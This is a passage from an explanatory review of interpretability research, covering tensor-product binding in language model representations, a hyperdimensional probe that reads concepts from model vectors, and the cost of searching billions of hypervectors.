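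Whether the vectors inside a language model have a bound structure is a separate matter that experiments can test. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They used sentences of one form, such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They took the model's vector *h* at the full stop and fitted

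h ≈ W (ACTOR ⊗ SUBJECT + SEE ⊗ VERB + CHEF ⊗ OBJECT) + b

where ⊗ is the tensor product and the word vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the offset *b* all come from training. The fit explained more than 60% of the variance in each language model, and more than 90% in three models built specifically to represent whole sentences.

They then tested whether the structure affects the model's output. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the model should continue with "actor". In a standard test called activation patching, researchers replace one of the model's internal vectors with the corresponding vector from a sentence about a linguist and see whether the answer changes to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead computed the replacement from their formula by swapping the word bound to SUBJECT. Across all layers and positions, the effects of the two methods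 correlated above 0.999 in all three models. This is good causal evidence that the fitted vectors describe something the models use.

The patching experiment is weaker evidence for binding in particular. Its word vectors had 128 components and its role vectors had 4, while the sentences contain only 82 different words in three roles. With that many components, W can assign an arbitrary vector to each combination of word and role. The formula can then fit any model in which subject, verb and object contribute separately and additively, even if "actor" as a subject has nothing in common with "actor" as an object. A true bound code would use the same word vector in each role.

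Leaving some combinations out of the fit is a better test. If the formula is fitted to "actor" only as a subject and still predicts the vector for "actor" as an object, the model must reuse something. Zhang and McCoy report that their formula generalises to omitted combinations, in an experiment they describe as exploratory. They chose the roles by hand and kept the sentence form fixed. Nested sentences, for which Smolensky and Plate invented their methods, remain untested.

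Even if transformers do bind, their vectors come without a codebook, so a person would first have to discover the roles and fillers.

### Reading a language model with a codebook

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, supply the missing codebook by training a translator. A probe is a small model that extracts information from the inner vectors of a larger one. This probe converts them into hypervectors that a program can query like Kanerva's country records. It covers 2,996 concepts, each with a random vector of 4,096 components. For the unfinished analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", the procedure is:

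1. Run the language model and collect its vectors at the last token from the second half of its layers. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the program sorts them into five groups and adds up the group averages. In the model OLMo-2, this reduces 33 vectors to one.
2. Pass the result through an encoder, a neural network with 55 to 71 million weights. The researchers train it to output sgn(DENMARK × KRONE + MEXICO × PESO).
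3. Multiply the output by a known concept such as MEXICO, and accept any codebook entry with a cosine above 0.1.

With a perfect encoder, PESO would have a cosine of 0.5 in step 3. The cosines of unrelated concepts have a standard deviation of 0.016, so the threshold is well above chance.

The encoder got about 93% of components right on familiar analogies in the training format, compared with 75% on shuffled inputs. The score on shuffled inputs is probably that high because of the sign rule. Half the components of a sum of two vectors are zero, and if the program turns all of these into −1, three quarters of every target's components are −1. An encoder that ignores its input and always outputs −1 would then score 75%.

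The main test used a different wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to":

| Model | Parameters | Model's next token is correct | Probe recovers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 26.7% | 69.2% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 36.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 35.2% | 89.1% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 51.9% | 88.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 8.1% | 86.6% |

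On average, the probe recovered the answer in 83% of cases and the models gave it in 35%. Bronzini and colleagues conclude that the models often represent an answer they fail to output. Llama 4's predictions provide some independent support for this. The model usually predicted a space first, but the right word was among its top five predictions half the time.

However, some of the probe's answers may come from its own training rather than from GPT-2. The new wording reuses the word pairs from training, so the encoder has already learned to output MEXICO × PESO for inputs about Mexico and currencies. It could detect "Mexico" and "currency" in GPT-2's vectors and supply "peso" even if GPT-2 had not computed it. In about 2% of cases, the probe returned a word linked to the right key in another category, as if it had answered "Canberra" to a question about Australia's language. Bronzini and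 colleagues attribute these cases to memorised pairs and say they can't measure how well their precautions work.

In the paper's two controls, the probe recovered the answer 8.0% of the time with shuffled inputs and 9.9% of the time when unbinding used concepts unrelated to the input. The probe therefore depends on the language model's vectors and on unbinding with a relevant concept, but neither control shows whether the answer comes from the language model or from the encoder. Hewitt and Liang, whom the paper cites for its controls, proposed a test that would help, which is to train the probe on arbitrary pairs, such as Mexico with "violin". If the probe learned those equally well, its success with real pairs would be weak evidence that the answer comes from the language model. Leaving Mexico's currency out of training while keeping "peso" for other countries would also help.

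A smaller concern is that the program uses the correct answer when choosing what to unbind. It tries several candidates and keeps the one whose result best matches the words of the analogy, including that answer. In 80% of cases it chose the obvious candidate, here MEXICO, so this probably didn't inflate the results much.

The researchers specified the bound structure as the training target, so its presence in the output isn't evidence of binding inside the language model either. A flexible enough encoder could produce the same structure from a model that stored its concepts in an entirely different way.

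The probe's failures on arithmetic are hard to interpret. For analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it found no concept in 89.5% of cases, averaged over Llama 4 and OLMo-2. The paper suggests that these analogies require more abstract reasoning and are rare in the models' training data. But they are also rare in the probe's training data, with 6,823 of 395,944 examples (1.7%), less than a third as many as country capitals. And since every number has its own random vector, learning to output 196 doesn't help the encoder with 198. Large language models have little trouble doubling 98 in ordinary use, so the failures probably reflect the probe's limits more than the models'.

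Bronzini and colleagues compared their results with sparse autoencoders, a popular method that breaks a network's vectors into features without a preset list of concepts. The answer was among the ten strongest features in 46% of cases, and among the strongest hundred in 82%. The probe had a codebook of 2,996 concepts to choose from, so the comparison mainly shows the value of knowing in advance what to search for. But the probe can't detect a concept outside its codebook, so an auditor looking for unexpected behaviour would need another tool.

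A second experiment dropped binding and trained the probe to output a bundle of the concepts in a question. The match was poorer, with a cosine of 0.53 compared with 0.24 for shuffled inputs. When Llama 3.1 answered wrongly, the concepts that the probe found after the answer were 8.0% less similar to the question than those before it, compared with 4.8% over all questions. The paper suggests that the model loses focus on the question. However, the correlation between question concepts and answer quality was only 0.2, and the drop in similarity may just reflect the other words that a wrong answer adds to the model's vectors.

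The main method only translates the language model's vectors into hypervectors, so it can't show that a concept causes anything. A preliminary experiment adds a decoder that translates hypervectors back into the model's vectors. The researchers removed the decoded vector for one language, such as French, from the model's state and added the vector for another, such as Spanish. Across the 56 ordered pairs of eight languages, the output was in the intended language about 64% of the time, ranging from 20% to 96%, so the decoded vectors affect the model. But each language is a single concept, and its hypervector serves only as a label for the decoder to look up. The experiment doesn't use binding, the operation that distinguishes this probe from others.

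### Searching a billion items

A probe with 2,996 concepts can compare its output with all of them. Rahimi's worry about searching a billion stored items applies to systems with far larger codebooks, such as those with an entry for every person or product.

Searching the items is harder than telling them apart. For 100 pairs, a billion candidates and a 1% error rate, the formula for plain sums gives a length of about 9,900 components. A billion vectors of 10,000 bits take up 1.25 terabytes, and comparing a query with all of them takes ten trillion bit operations. A crossbar could make all the comparisons at once, but it would need more than ten million times as many devices as IBM's prototype had.

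Because information is spread evenly across a hypervector, a program can look up the original of a noisy vector by comparing only some of the bits. For example, unbinding from a record of three pairs with the sign rule gives a vector that has a cosine of 0.5 with its original, which means the two agree in 75% of their bits. The program can then compare only the first 500 of 10,000 bits and keep entries that match in at least 340. The right entry passes more than 99.9% of the time, and a wrong one almost never does, even when there are a billion entries. This cuts the work to a twentieth, though the program still has to visit every entry.

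When there is little noise, an index avoids comparing the query with every item. The program picks 30 bit positions and groups the items by their values at those positions. With a billion items and about a billion possible combinations, each group holds roughly one item. If 5% of the query's bits are wrong, all 30 chosen bits are right 21% of the time, so 20 such indexes with different positions find the item in 99% of cases. The program then makes 20 lookups instead of a billion comparisons. If 25% of the bits are wrong, it needs about 26,000 indexes for the same success rate, and scanning 500 bits per item is the better choice.

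A fast search over a billion items is therefore realistic for a nearly clean hypervector, but one retrieved from a record of only three pairs is already too noisy for this kind of index. Building items from parts avoids storing them all, since three codebooks of 1,000 entries give a billion products. However, errors between factors began to matter for Kent's resonators at about 560 entries per codebook with 10,000 components, which is below the 1,000 needed here. People's names and faces also don't come as products of a few known factors, so someone would first have to train a network to encode them that way.
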